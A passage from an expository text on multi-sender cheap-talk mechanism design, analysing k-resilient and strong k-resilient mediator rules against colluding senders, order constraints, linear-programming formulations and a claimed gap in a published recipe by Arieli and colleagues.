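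The rule of following sender 2 fails the strong test at k = 2. In state 1, sender 1 can raise the chance of action 0 from 0 to 1 by bribing sender 2 or taking over sender 2's account. Sender 1 gains 10 and sender 2 loses 1, so any bribe between 1 and 10 leaves both better off. Majority rule with a coin toss also fails the strong test, but the same pair can only force a tie, so sender 1 gains 5 instead of 10.

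The rule also depends on the designer being right about sender 2. If sender 2 is secretly a rival who never wants a sale, it can stop every sale of a good car by lying alone. Honest errors also do more harm under this rule. If each sender independently misreports by accident 5% of the time, a receiver who relies on sender 2 takes the wrong action 5% of the time, compared with about 0.7% under majority rule with a coin toss. k-resilience doesn't capture this difference, because it concerns only lies from which all the liars gain.

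### Pacts made before the state is known

The last column of the coin-toss table shows that senders 1 and 4 each gain on average from the advance pact described earlier. The rule therefore fails the 2-resilience test when the coalition forms before the state is known, even though it passed when each state was tested separately.

Formal definitions differ in how they compare payoffs. Abraham and colleagues compare them state by state in a game like this one. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* averages payoffs over everything the coalition might learn in its definition for games without a mediator, but its definition for mediated games requires the comparison to hold separately for each thing the coalition might learn.

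Arieli and colleagues define resilience in terms of each sender's expected payoff from a whole plan, averaged over states, but Lemma 2 compares payoffs state by state. They conclude that majority rule with this kind of tie-break is 2-resilient in a four-sender game that includes Example A as a special case, but it is not 2-resilient under their own definition, taken literally. Lemma 2 is correct for coalitions that form after the senders learn the state. For coalitions that form earlier, its inequalities are necessary for resilience but not sufficient.

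Strong k-resilience does not depend on when the coalition forms, because a member who gains on average must also gain in at least one state. This argument does not work for k-resilience, because even if some member fails to gain in each state, it can be a different member each time, and then every member can gain on average.

Such deals are possible under weak conditions. Suppose one sender always wants action 0, with stakes a1 and a2 in states 1 and 2, and another always wants action 1, with stakes b1 and b2. Suppose also that honest reports lead to action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 2, as in Example A, and that the two senders together can shift the result in both states. Let u be the amount by which their plan raises the chance of action 0 in state 1, multiplied by the probability of state 1. Let v be the amount by which it lowers the chance of action 0 in state 2, multiplied by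 the probability of state 2. The first sender gains a1·u − a2·v and the second gains b2·v − b1·u. Both gains are positive if a2/a1 < u/v < b2/b1, and the senders can find such a plan whenever a2/a1 < b2/b1.

The sender who wins in each state must care relatively more about that state than the other sender does. In Example A, a2/a1 is 1/10 and b2/b1 is 10. Much smaller differences also suffice, such as stakes of 11 and 10 for the first sender and 10 and 10 for the second, but the gains are then small. Legislators who trade votes on different bills make the same kind of deal.

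Senders 1 and 4 still need some way to enforce their pact. On a review site, two accounts that review many of the same products may manage this without a contract, because either can stop cooperating if the other stops.

### Repairing the tie-break

The designer can remove the deal by changing the rule for two of the six possible two-two ties. If senders 2 and 3 agree in a tie, the mediator follows them. In the other four ties, the mediator tosses a coin as before.

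Senders 1 and 4 now cannot change the result by lying together, because senders 2 and 3 still report the truth and the mediator follows them. Any coalition that can change the result must include sender 2 or sender 3. Both are technicians who already get their preferred action in each state, so they lose from any lie that changes the action. The repaired rule is therefore k-resilient for every k, whether coalitions form before or after the state is known, and regardless of the probabilities of the states or the sizes of the stakes.

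The honest outcome is the same as before, so the receiver's test is unaffected. But the repaired rule is not strong 2-resilient, because senders 1 and 2 can still force a coin toss in state 1, which gives sender 1 a gain of 5. The repair also requires the designer to know which senders are the technicians, whereas simple majority rule treats all senders alike.

The general test for deals made in advance is a set of linear inequalities. For each coalition, the designer finds how far its members can raise or lower the chance of action 0 in each state. The coalition has a profitable deal if some set of changes within those limits gives every member a positive average gain. The designer can check this with linear programming, but needs to know the probabilities and the stakes, whereas Lemma 2 requires only the direction of each sender's preference.

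A designer who doesn't know the stakes can apply a stricter test by checking whether any plan lets every member of the coalition win in at least one state. If so, that plan is profitable for every member under some set of stakes. If not, the coalition has no profitable deal, whatever the stakes. The repaired rule passes this test because a technician never wins by lying.

### Where a check can go wrong

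When testing a rule against coalitions, it is easy to leave out members who tell the truth. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* explicitly allows for them, on the grounds that a member's commitment to an honest ballot is part of the group's joint plan. Under the strong standard, including them can change whether the rule passes.

For example, add a third technician, sender 5, to Example A. The mediator follows the majority, except that it tosses a coin if sender 2 is the only one to report state 2. In state 1, sender 2 can lie alone and lose 0.5 while sender 1, who tells the truth, gains 5. If sender 1 also lies, the mediator follows the majority, which is three reports of state 1 to two of state 2. The strong test in Arieli and colleagues' proof counts only senders whose reports change, so this rule passes it for k = 2. But the rule doesn't meet their definition, because senders 1 and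 2 form a coalition of two in which one member gains.

Checking only the largest coalitions is also a mistake. Suppose there are five senders, two dealers and three technicians who want the customer to choose correctly. The mediator recommends buying if at least three senders call the car good, tosses a coin if exactly two do, and recommends against buying otherwise. If the car is bad, the two dealers can both gain by lying together. But every coalition of three includes a technician, who loses if the chance of a sale goes up. A designer who tests only groups of three would wrongly conclude that the rule is 3-resilient.

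In the game from Halpern, exactly two players gain by switching together, and any third member of the coalition is worse off. So to test for k-resilience, the designer has to check coalitions of every size up to k. For strong k-resilience, checking coalitions of exactly k is enough, provided that the designer lets some members tell the truth. A smaller coalition that benefits one member can add truthful members until it reaches size k, and that member still gains.

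When a coalition can make deals across states, it is not enough to test whether its members gain by always lying. In Example A with the original coin toss, suppose that state 1 has a probability of 95%. If senders 1 and 4 always lie, sender 1 expects to gain 4.725 but sender 4 expects to lose 0.225, so the pact looks unattractive. But if they agree to lie every time in state 2 and only once in every 19 times in state 1, each expects to gain 0.225. As long as both states are possible, the two senders can choose how often to lie in each so that both expect to gain. The original rule is therefore not safe against a pact made in advance, whatever the probabilities of the two states.

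## Finding which outcomes can be implemented

Designers more often start with an outcome rather than a rule to test. For example, a designer may want a customer to buy every good car and no bad one, and need to know whether any rule can produce that outcome without giving a coalition a reason to lie. Trying out rules is impractical because, even with four senders and two states, a rule has fourteen entries for split reports, and each can be any number from 0 to 1.

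Theorem 1 of Arieli and colleagues makes the search unnecessary. For every game and every k, there is a list of order constraints of the form xi ≤ xj, where i and j are states. A k-resilient truthful mechanism can implement an outcome if and only if the outcome passes the receiver's test and satisfies every constraint on the list. The same is true of strong k-resilience, with a list that contains all the k-resilience constraints and often others. The lists depend only on which action each sender prefers in each state, not on how strongly. The probabilities of the states matter only for the receiver's test.

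### Where an order constraint comes from

In Example A with k = 2, suppose senders 1 and 2 report state 1 while senders 3 and 4 report state 2. The mediator knows that somebody is lying but not who.

If the true state is 1, the liars are sender 3, a technician, and sender 4, the dealer. Both want action 1, so they would gain by lowering the chance of action 0. The rule is therefore 2-resilient only if f(1, 1, 2, 2) ≥ x1. If the true state is 2, the liars are sender 1, the rival, and sender 2, the other technician. Both want action 0, so 2-resilience also requires f(1, 1, 2, 2) ≤ x2.

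The mediator has to pick one number that deters lying in both cases, so x1 ≤ f(1, 1, 2, 2) ≤ x2. If x1 were larger than x2, no such number would exist, and one of the two pairs would gain by lying. Every order constraint comes from a report like this one, which could have come from either of two states with different liars in each.

In Example A this constraint does not lower the receiver's payoff. The receiver's average payoff is (1 − x1 + x2)/2, and the receiver can get 1/2 by ignoring the mediator, so the receiver's test also requires x1 ≤ x2.

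The dealer and the rival in the two-sender car market faced the same kind of constraint. In their earlier paper on two senders who can only lie alone, Arieli and colleagues proved that xi ≤ xj must hold whenever one sender strictly wants action 1 in state i and the other strictly wants action 0 in state j, and that this is the only condition needed on the senders' side. The condition applies in both directions for the dealer and the rival, so x1 and x2 had to be equal.

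### The test for k-resilience

With more senders, the constraint xi ≤ xj requires a split report that meets two conditions. First, at most k senders did not report i, and all of them strictly prefer action 1 in state i. They are lying if state i is true, so f has to be at least xi. Second, at most k senders did not report j, and all of them strictly prefer action 0 in state j. They are lying if state j is true, so f has to be at most xj.

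When k is below n, such a report exists if and only if all of the following hold.

1. 2k is at least n.
2. Every sender strictly wants action 1 in state i or strictly wants action 0 in state j.
3. At most k senders lack the wish for action 1 in state i.
4. At most k senders lack the wish for action 0 in state j.

A sender cannot report both i and j, so every sender is lying in state i, in state j, or in both. At most k senders can lie in each state, and the two groups of liars must together include all n senders, which gives condition 1. Every sender must also have a motive to lie in at least one of the two states, which gives condition 2. A sender who does not want action 1 in state i cannot be one of the liars when i is true, and so must report i. All such senders are lying if j is true, so there can be at most k of them, which gives condition 3. Condition 4 follows in the same way.

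If the four conditions hold, the report is easy to construct. Each sender who does not want action 1 in state i reports i, and each sender who does not want action 0 in state j reports j. Every sender wants at least one of these, so no sender has to report both states. The remaining senders can report either state, and because 2k is at least n, they can be divided so that at most k senders report each state.

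Condition 2 fails, and the constraint disappears for every k, if even one sender wants action 0 in state i and action 1 in state j. The same happens if a sender is indifferent in both states, because that sender prefers neither action. A sender who is indifferent in every state therefore removes every order constraint, and the mediator can follow that sender's report. This is one of the less convincing consequences of k-resilience, since a neutral sender might still lie as a favour.

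The list of constraints can grow with k. Suppose Example A has a third kind of car, with a small fault that bothers the technicians but not the customer. In state 3, when the car is of this kind, the customer wants to buy (action 1), both technicians want no sale (action 0), and the rival and the dealer want the same as always. At k = 2 the constraints are x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ x3. The customer's ideal outcome, x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, satisfies both.

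Suppose k = 3 and the dealer reports state 3 while the others report state 2. If the true state is 2, the dealer is lying alone and wants a sale, so f ≥ x2. If it is 3, the rival and both technicians are lying and none of them wants a sale, so f ≤ x3. Therefore x2 ≤ x3. Swapping the two states gives x3 ≤ x2, so x2 = x3 and the mediator has to treat the two kinds of faulty car alike. If the states have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the customer earns 1 for each right choice, the mediator does best by recommending against both kinds. The customer's average payoff is then 0.8, compared with 1 at k = 2 and 0.7 with no advice.

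### Why one split report is enough

Every inequality in Lemma 2, the case-by-case test of a given rule, compares a possible set of reports with the honest one, in which all senders name the same state. No inequality compares two split reports, so a longer chain from xi to xj must pass through a unanimous report at least at every second step. The chain can be divided at those unanimous reports into short links such as xi ≤ f(split) ≤ xh and xh ≤ f(another split) ≤ xj. A complete list of the short links therefore covers everything that the long chains imply.

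This shows that the constraints are necessary. They are also sufficient, because the mediator can choose the entry for each split report separately. For a given split report, some states set a lower limit on f and others set an upper limit. If every lower limit is at most every upper limit, some value of f satisfies all the limits. Each of these comparisons, between a lower limit xi and an upper limit xj, is an order constraint. So if the outcome satisfies all the order constraints, each split report has an acceptable value, and a rule that uses these values is k-resilient.

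The number of possible coalitions grows exponentially with the number of senders, but the designer doesn't have to check each one, because the four conditions only require counting senders for each ordered pair of states. With twenty senders and five states, there are 20 ordered pairs, so the designer checks each sender's preferences 20 times. That makes 400 checks in all, compared with more than a trillion for the same case earlier.

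For pacts made before the state is known, the order constraints, like Lemma 2 itself, are still necessary but may not be enough.

### When all the senders can lie together

If k = n, conditions 1, 3 and 4 always hold, so only condition 2 matters. The coalition can now also replace one unanimous report with another. If every sender wants action 1 in state i, they can all report j, which gives xi ≤ xj without a split report. Condition 2 already includes this case, because every sender has the first of the two wishes.

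Three dealers who always want a sale show how much this last step can matter. At k = 3 they all want action 1 in both states, so x1 ≤ x2 and x2 ≤ x1. The advice then carries no information, and the customer never buys. At k = 2 there are no order constraints, because three senders never want action 0, which is more than condition 4 allows. The mediator can therefore implement the customer's ideal outcome even when two of the three dealers collude. It can do this by recommending a purchase only if all three call the car good, so that one "bad" report blocks the recommendation even if the other two dealers lie. Majority rule would not work, because two lying dealers could outvote the third.

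### The receiver's best outcome

If gi is the receiver's gain in state i from action 1 rather than action 0, the receiver's average payoff is the payoff from always playing 1, minus

p1·x1·g1 + ... + pm·xm·gm.

This is linear in the unknowns x1, ..., xm, and so are the order constraints and the limits 0 ≤ xi ≤ 1. Finding the receiver's best outcome is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns. The designer can leave out the receiver's test because both constant outcomes, always 0 and always 1, satisfy every order constraint, so the best outcome is at least as good for the receiver as either of them.

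When the senders are honest, the receiver can also get the best payoff without a lottery. Given any outcome that satisfies the order constraints, the mediator can draw a number t at random between 0 and 1 and recommend action 0 in exactly those states where xi > t. For each t this outcome is deterministic, and it satisfies the constraints because if xi ≤ xj and xi > t, then xj > t. Averaging over t gives back the original outcome, so the receiver's original payoff is the average of the payoffs for the different values of t. At least one of the deterministic outcomes is therefore at least as good for the receiver as the original.

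The outcomes that satisfy the constraints form a solid whose corners' coordinates are all 0 or 1. In *Two Poset Polytopes*, Stanley (1986) described this solid for any partial order and called it the order polytope. States that must have equal chances count as a single point in the order.

The designer must then choose the set of states in which the mediator recommends action 0. If the set contains i and there is a constraint xi ≤ xj, the set must also contain j. Operations researchers call this the closure problem and solve it with network-flow methods. Planners of open-pit mines face the same problem, because they can dig out a block only after removing the blocks above it.

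For two senders who can only lie alone and are never indifferent, Arieli and colleagues narrowed the mediator's choice to four rules. Under all four, the mediator recommends the action that both senders and the receiver want whenever all three agree. The rules differ in what the mediator recommends in every other state: sender 1's preferred action, sender 2's preferred action, always action 0, or always action 1.

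Design problems with two actions are not always this easy. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studied a single sender who, before learning the state, promises payments that depend on the state and the receiver's action. Finding the sender's best fixed promise is NP-hard, so no fast method for it is known. The problem becomes easy if the sender can instead publicly announce a lottery over promises and keep the drawn promise private, and the best lottery needs at most two promises.

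### The senders' best outcome

A designer may instead want to maximize the payoff of one sender, or the total payoff of everyone. The problem is still a linear program, but it must now include the receiver's test, and the best outcome may need a lottery. In the car market, for example, the dealers' best outcome is x1 = 0 and x2 = 2/3.

A game with six equally likely states, from the earlier paper by Arieli and colleagues, shows the effect of the order constraints on both sides. All the senders have the same preferences, and each has a stake of 1 in every state.

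| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's preferred action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver's stake | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Senders' preferred action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If there are three senders and each can only lie alone, there are no order constraints. The senders' best outcome is then x = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.45), which gives each about 0.758 on average. A single sender could get exactly the same amount by committing in advance to a policy for disclosing the state, as in Bayesian persuasion.

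If two senders can collude, action 0 must be at least as likely in each of states 2, 3 and 4, where the senders want it, as in each of states 1, 5 and 6, where they do not. The previous outcome breaks this rule because x6 is 0.45 and x4 is 0. The senders' best outcome is now x = (0, 1, 10/19, 0, 0, 0), which gives them about 0.754. The same constraints apply when there are only two senders and they cannot collude, and Arieli and colleagues calculated this figure for that case.

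If all three can collude, states in which the senders want the same action must also have the same chance of action 0. Let a be that chance in states 1, 5 and 6, and b the chance in states 2, 3 and 4. The order constraints require a ≤ b. The receiver's test requires a ≥ 3b, so both must be 0. The receiver then always plays action 1, and the senders get 0.5, the same as a single sender gets by cheap talk.

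| Senders who can collude | Receiver's best payoff | Senders' best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.758 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.754 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The senders' best payoff also falls as more of them can collude. Each would do better if the three could not all collude, because the receiver would then have a reason to listen to them. The table is the same for k-resilience and strong k-resilience, since senders with identical preferences always gain or lose together.

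### The test for the strong standard

Under the strong standard, truthful members of a coalition count too, so every sender's gain matters when fewer than k senders lie. Applying this to split reports gives a shorter test than the one for k-resilience. The constraint xi ≤ xj applies in these cases:

- If 2k is less than n, never.
- If 2k = n, when one sender strictly wants action 1 in state i and a different sender strictly wants action 0 in state j.
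- If 2k is more than n and k is less than n, when some sender strictly wants action 1 in state i and some sender, who may be the same one, strictly wants action 0 in state j.
- If k = n, when either of these wishes occurs.

When 2k = n, a set of reports that could have come from either state i or state j must split the senders into two equal groups, one reporting i and the other reporting j. Exactly k senders are then lying whichever state is true. The sender who gains in state i must have reported j, and the sender who gains in state j must have reported i, so they must be different senders.

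When 2k is larger than n, the designer can choose a report that would contain fewer than k liars if state i were true. A sender who truthfully reports i in that state can then still gain as a member of the coalition, and would be one of the liars if state j were true. When k = n, the whole group can switch from one unanimous report to another, so one sender who gains from the switch is enough.

For k between n/2 and n, any outcome that can be implemented must give action 0 the same probability c in all states where some senders want action 0 and others want action 1. The probability must be at least c in states where every sender who cares wants action 0, and at most c in states where every sender who cares wants action 1. The mediator can therefore give the receiver some information about states in which the senders agree, but can't help the receiver tell apart the states in which they disagree.

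### Examples A and B

In Example A at k = 2, the dealer wants action 1 in state 2, and a different sender, the rival, wants action 0 in state 1. Under the strong test, these preferences together give x2 ≤ x1. The constraint x1 ≤ x2 still applies, so x1 = x2.

Senders 1 and 2 may report state 2 while senders 3 and 4 report state 1. If the state is 1, the liars are the rival and a technician, who want opposite actions. Any change from x1 benefits one of them, so f(2, 2, 1, 1) must equal x1. If the state is 2, the liars are a technician and the dealer, who also disagree, so f(2, 2, 1, 1) must equal x2. Therefore x1 = x2, and the receiver learns nothing. The receiver earns 1/2 under strong k-resilience, compared with 1 under k-resilience.

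Example B has the same two equally likely states and four senders, but the disagreement takes a different form.

| | Preferred action in state 1 | Preferred action in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Senders 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Receiver | 0 | 1 |

The receiver earns 1 for the right action and 0 otherwise. Sender 1 always wants the receiver to choose the wrong action, and the other three senders want what the receiver wants. The receiver's ideal outcome is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, and the receiver's test is x2 ≤ x1.

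There are no order constraints for k-resilience, for any k. The constraint x1 ≤ x2 applies only if every sender wants action 1 in state 1 or action 0 in state 2, and senders 2, 3 and 4 want neither. The constraint x2 ≤ x1 applies only if every sender wants action 1 in state 2 or action 0 in state 1, and sender 1 wants neither. Every outcome that passes the receiver's test is therefore k-resilient for all k, and the receiver can get a payoff of 1 even if all four senders can collude.

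Under the strong standard at k = 2, the constraint x2 ≤ x1 applies, because senders 2 and 3 supply the two wishes. The constraint x1 ≤ x2 does not apply, because only sender 1 has either of the wishes it requires. The strong standard therefore requires no more than the receiver's test, and the receiver still gets 1. At k = 3, sender 1 can supply both wishes alone, so x1 = x2 and the receiver gets 1/2.

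The table gives the order constraints, followed by the receiver's best payoff.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, k-resilient | none; 1 | x1 ≤ x2; 1 | x1 ≤ x2; 1 |
| Example A, strong | none; 1 | x1 = x2; 1/2 | x1 = x2; 1/2 |
| Example B, k-resilient | none; 1 | none; 1 | none; 1 |
| Example B, strong | none; 1 | x2 ≤ x1; 1 | x1 = x2; 1/2 |

In both examples, the k-resilient payoffs can also be achieved when coalitions form before the state is known, because the mediator can follow the report of sender 2, who has the same preferences as the receiver.

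### A gap in the published recipe

For Example B at k = 3, the method in section 4.2 of Arieli and colleagues' paper gives a different answer. To test whether xi ≤ xj applies, the method is to look for a way to divide the senders into a group that reports i and a group that reports j, each with at most k members. Someone in the group that reports i must want action 0 in state j, and someone in the group that reports j must want action 1 in state i. This takes into account only the preferences of senders who are lying. In Example B, sender 1 is the only one who wants action 1 in state 1 and the only one who wants action 0 in state 2, but sender 1 cannot be in both groups. The method therefore misses the constraint x1 ≤ x2 and accepts x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

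No strong 3-resilient mechanism can implement that outcome. Suppose that senders 1 and 2 report state 1 while senders 3 and 4 report state 2, and let q be the probability that the rule assigns to action 0 given these reports.

- If the true state is 1, senders 3 and 4 are lying. Together with sender 1, who is telling the truth, they form a coalition of three. Sender 1 wants action 1, which never happens when everyone is honest, so sender 1 gains unless q = 1.
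- If the true state is 2, senders 1 and 2 are lying. Sender 1 wants action 0, which never happens when everyone is honest, so sender 1 gains unless q = 0.

Since q cannot be both 1 and 0, sender 1 gains in one state or the other under any rule. The paper's definition covers the coalition of senders 1, 3 and 4, but the method in section 4.2 leaves it out.

The gap matters only when 2k > n and k < n. When 2k = n, a report that could have come from both states always has exactly k liars, which leaves no room for a truthful member. When k = n, the paper's method accounts for a unanimous lie. Between these limits, the method fails exactly when one sender is both the only person who wants action 1 in state i and the only person who wants action 0 in state j. It also misses the constraint when there are three or more states, because it uses only reports that name i or j. The paper's ordering of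 reports would give the constraint if the method included other reports, since sender 1 could name a third state and be lying in both cases.

Theorem 1 still holds. The correct list consists of order constraints, and the designer can compute it by looking for two wishes per pair of states. No published correction seems to exist. The preprint that Arieli and colleagues posted in July 2023 has a single version, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists the 2023 conference paper without a journal version or an erratum. A designer who uses the published method with k above n/2 should check for a lone dissenter of this kind.

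### What disagreement among senders does

Disagreement among senders can remove constraints for k-resilience but add them for strong k-resilience. A k-resilience constraint applies only if every sender involved has a motive to deviate, so adding a sender with contrary wishes can remove it. A strong k-resilience constraint requires at most two senders with such a motive, so adding a sender can supply a missing motive but cannot remove the constraint. The two lists of constraints are identical when all senders want the same thing, and they differ more as the senders' interests diverge.

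In the example of the seller with eleven fake accounts and ten genuine reviewers, n = 21 and k = 11. The seller's accounts always want a sale, and the genuine reviewers want the customer to buy only good products. Nobody wants to stop the sale of a good product, so even the strong standard doesn't force the site to treat good and bad products the same. The site can implement the customer's ideal outcome by recommending against a product whenever ten or more accounts call it bad. Even if all eleven fake accounts lie about a bad product, the ten genuine reports are enough to block the sale.

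If a competitor who never wants a sale replaces one of the genuine reviewers, the low threshold that kept the seller in check becomes a problem, since any ten accounts can block a good product. Raising the threshold to eleven would let the seller's accounts push through a bad one. No other rule does better. The competitor wants action 0 when the product is good and the seller wants action 1 when it is bad, and under the strong test this is enough to require that good and bad products have the same chance of a recommendation, so the customer learns nothing.

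Under k-resilience, the customer's ideal outcome can still be implemented for every k despite the competitor, because each of the nine genuine reviewers would lose by helping to mislead the customer unless the competitor paid them.

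## Building the mediator's rule for split reports

If an outcome satisfies the order constraints, some rule implements it without rewarding any coalition. To find that rule, the designer must choose the probability of action 0 for every split report. Arieli and colleagues give a method for this in the proof of their Proposition 3, and their Theorem 2 shows that a computer can apply it quickly.

### The recipe

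For k-resilience, the mediator handles a set of reports as follows.

1. If all senders report the same state w, recommend action 0 with probability xw.
2. Otherwise, take each state w in turn and find the senders who did not report it. They are the liars if w is the true state. If there are more than k of them, skip w.
3. If all of these senders strictly want action 1 in state w, xw is a lower limit. If they all strictly want action 0, xw is an upper limit. In any other case, w sets no limit.
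4. Let L be the largest lower limit and U the smallest upper limit. Recommend action 0 with probability (L + U)/2.
5. If there is no upper limit, use 1. If there is an upper limit but no lower one, use 0.

This rule never rewards a coalition. The order constraints guarantee that L ≤ U, so the midpoint lies between the two limits. Suppose that w is the true state and all the liars want action 0. Their reports make xw an upper limit, so U is at most xw. The mediator then sets the chance of action 0 to either the midpoint, which is at most U, or 0. Neither exceeds xw, so the liars do not gain. The same argument works in reverse if they all want action 1. If the liars want different actions, no response can benefit all of them.

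The values 1 and 0 in step 5 are the harshest possible punishments. When there is a lower limit but no upper limit, every group that could share a motive for the lie wants action 1, so the mediator recommends action 0 with certainty.

Any number from L to U is as safe as the midpoint. If every xi is 0 or 1, the designer can use one of the limits instead and never needs a lottery. The same reports then always lead to the same recommendation, so outsiders can more easily check that the mediator followed the rule.

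### Computing one entry at a time

With n senders and m states, there are m^n possible sets of reports, or about 95 trillion for twenty senders and five states. Arieli and colleagues point out that a full description of the rule must cover at least m^k of these sets, so no fast method can write it all down when k is large.

The mediator never needs the whole rule, because each decision involves only one set of reports. With twenty reports and five states, the mediator compares each report with each state and looks up one preference, which takes 100 checks. Theorem 2 states that, in general, the time to compute an entry grows only polynomially with the number of states and senders. The mediator can therefore publish the recipe, the outcome and the assumed preferences instead of a table, and anyone can work out the response to any set of reports.

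A state can limit an entry only if at least n − k senders reported it. With twenty senders and k = 10, at most two states can limit any one entry. If no state has ten reports, more than ten senders must be lying, and the guarantee does not apply. The recipe gives 1 in that case, but the designer could just as well choose the action that the receiver would take without advice.

### The table for Example A

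In Example A at k = 2, the receiver's ideal outcome is x1 = 0, x2 = 1. The table covers all sixteen sets of reports. The last column gives a milder alternative within the same limits.

| Reports | Limits on the chance of action 0 | Recipe | Milder choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All report 1 | fixed | 0 | 0 |
| All report 2 | fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Only sender 1 reports 2 | at most 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only sender 2, 3 or 4 reports 2 | at least 0 | 1 | 0 |
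| Only sender 4 reports 1 | at least 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only sender 1, 2 or 3 reports 1 | at most 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 report 1, 1 and 4 report 2 | at most 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 report 1, 2 and 3 report 2 | at least 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and one technician report 1, the others 2 | from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 and one technician report 1, the others 2 | none | 1 | 1/2 |

The order constraint x1 ≤ x2 comes from the split reports in which sender 1 and one technician report state 1. Only these reports have both a lower and an upper limit, so the recipe uses a midpoint only for them.

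The recipe's entries for three-to-one reports are k-resilient, but they lead to bad decisions when senders make mistakes. If sender 2 mistakenly calls a good car bad while the other three call it good, the recipe has the customer walk away. This punishment deters lying by a technician who wants the sale, but it also hurts the customer. If each sender misreports by accident 5% of the time, the customer takes the wrong action about 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% under majority rule with a coin toss for ties.

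These entries also help accomplices. In state 1, if only sender 4 lies, sender 4 loses 1 and sender 1 gains 10. In state 2 the two can swap roles, so if they agree to this before learning the state, each has an expected gain of 4.5.

The milder choice is the repaired majority rule from the earlier discussion of deals across states. Arieli and colleagues also follow a majority of three in their four-sender example, although their general recipe would not always do so. A mediator can therefore sensibly start with the response that would be best if the disagreement were an honest mistake, and change it only as far as the limits require.

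### The table for Example B under the strong standard

Strong k-resilience requires a different step 3. If exactly k senders did not report w, the designer looks only at those senders. If fewer than k senders did not report w, the designer looks at all the senders, because the coalition can then include truthful ones. In either case, xw is a lower limit if any of the senders the designer looks at wants action 1 in state w, and an upper limit if any of them wants action 0. If it is both, the entry must equal xw.

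In Example B, where only sender 1 wants the receiver to choose wrongly, the ideal outcome is x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

- When three senders report the same state w, there is one liar if w is true, so everyone's wishes count. The senders disagree in both states, so the entry must equal xw, and the mediator follows the majority.
- In a tie, there are two liars whichever state is true, so only their wishes count. Suppose sender 1 is in the pair that reports state 2. If the state is 1, sender 1 is lying and wants action 1, so the chance of action 0 must be at least x1 = 1. The mediator must therefore act on the other pair's report.
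- If sender 1 is in the pair that reports state 1, the same reasoning in state 2 gives a chance of at most x2 = 0. The mediator again acts on the other pair's report.

The mediator therefore has no choice in any of the fourteen split entries. It must follow the majority and, in a tie, side with the pair that does not contain sender 1.

Checking the possible coalitions confirms that the rule works. One liar cannot change the result, even with an accomplice who reports truthfully. If sender 1 and one other sender lie, the two honest senders win the tie. If two of senders 2, 3 and 4 lie, they win the tie and the receiver makes the wrong choice, but both liars end up worse off. Sender 1 gains but cannot join them, because a coalition can have only two members.

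The published recipe gives a different table because its strong test counts only the liars' wishes, which is the gap described earlier. If sender 2 alone reports state 2 when the state is 1, the only suspect wants action 0. The recipe therefore sets an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit, and recommends action 1 for certain, so sender 1 gains without lying. The same happens whenever sender 2, 3 or 4 is the lone dissenter, which makes six of the eight three-to-one entries wrong. With the corrected step 3, the recipe works and is still fast, so Theorem 2 holds for the strong standard too.

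### Why three actions are harder

With two actions, a lie can only raise or lower a single number, but with three, the entry for a split report consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and a lie can change all of them at once.

Suppose the customer can buy the car, lease it or walk away, and the honest recommendation in the current state is to lease. Compared with a lease, a sale is worth 3 more to the dealer and 1 less to the rival, while walking away is worth 1 less to the dealer and 3 more to the rival. If the dealer and the rival lie together, the rival loses when the mediator responds with "buy", and the dealer loses when it responds with "walk away". Both responses pass the k-resilience test, but a coin toss between them gives each liar an expected gain of 1.

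k-resilience therefore requires that at least one of the dealer and the rival does not gain. A linear program cannot express this either-or condition, because every average of two solutions to a linear program is also a solution. With two actions the problem does not arise, because liars who want different actions can never both gain.

The designer could solve a linear program for every way of choosing which member must not gain from each joint lie. In a game with four senders, two states and k = 2, there are twelve joint lies by two senders, so this could take 2^12 = 4,096 programs. With more than two states, this method can also miss deviations that mix lies. For example, one false report may lead to "buy" and another to "walk away". Neither lie alone benefits both the dealer and the rival, but both may gain on average if they toss a coin to choose which to tell.

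A coalition has no profitable lie or lottery over lies in a given state exactly when its members can be given nonnegative weights, not all zero, such that no lie has a positive weighted total gain. In the example, let w be the dealer's weight and 1 − w the rival's. Ruling out the first lie requires 3w − (1 − w) ≤ 0, so w is at most 1/4. Ruling out the second requires w to be at least 3/4, so no weight rules out both. These conditions are linear when the weights are fixed, but the designer has to find the weights and the rule together, so the conditions contain products of unknowns.

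Strong k-resilience avoids this difficulty because it requires that no member gains from any lie, and each such requirement is a linear inequality. For four senders, two states, three actions and k = 2, there are 56 inequalities. Adding the receiver's conditions gives a linear program that any standard solver can solve immediately. But the number of inequalities and the number of unknown entries both grow exponentially with k.

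With three actions, the designer also can't remove the split reports from the problem by comparing limits in pairs. That works with two actions because each entry is a point on a line. With three, an entry is a point in a triangle, and each inequality restricts it to the part of the triangle on one side of a line. Any two of three such parts can overlap even when no point lies in all three, so the designer has to consider them together. The angle of each line also depends on how much a sender values one action relative to the others, so the designer needs to know more than the order of the sender's preferences.

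The mediator can shorten the list by using only counting rules, which depend only on how many senders report each state. For twenty senders and five states, this cuts the number of entries from 95 trillion to 10,626. But this restriction can exclude outcomes that other rules could implement. In Example B, the tie-break has to single out sender 1, so no counting rule achieves the receiver's ideal outcome under the strong standard at k = 2.

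### What is known beyond two actions

Arieli and colleagues listed the case of more than two actions as an open problem in their paper on two senders, and they still assumed two actions in their later paper on coalitions. Majority rule works for any number of actions when fewer than half the senders can collude, so the difficulty arises when half or more can.

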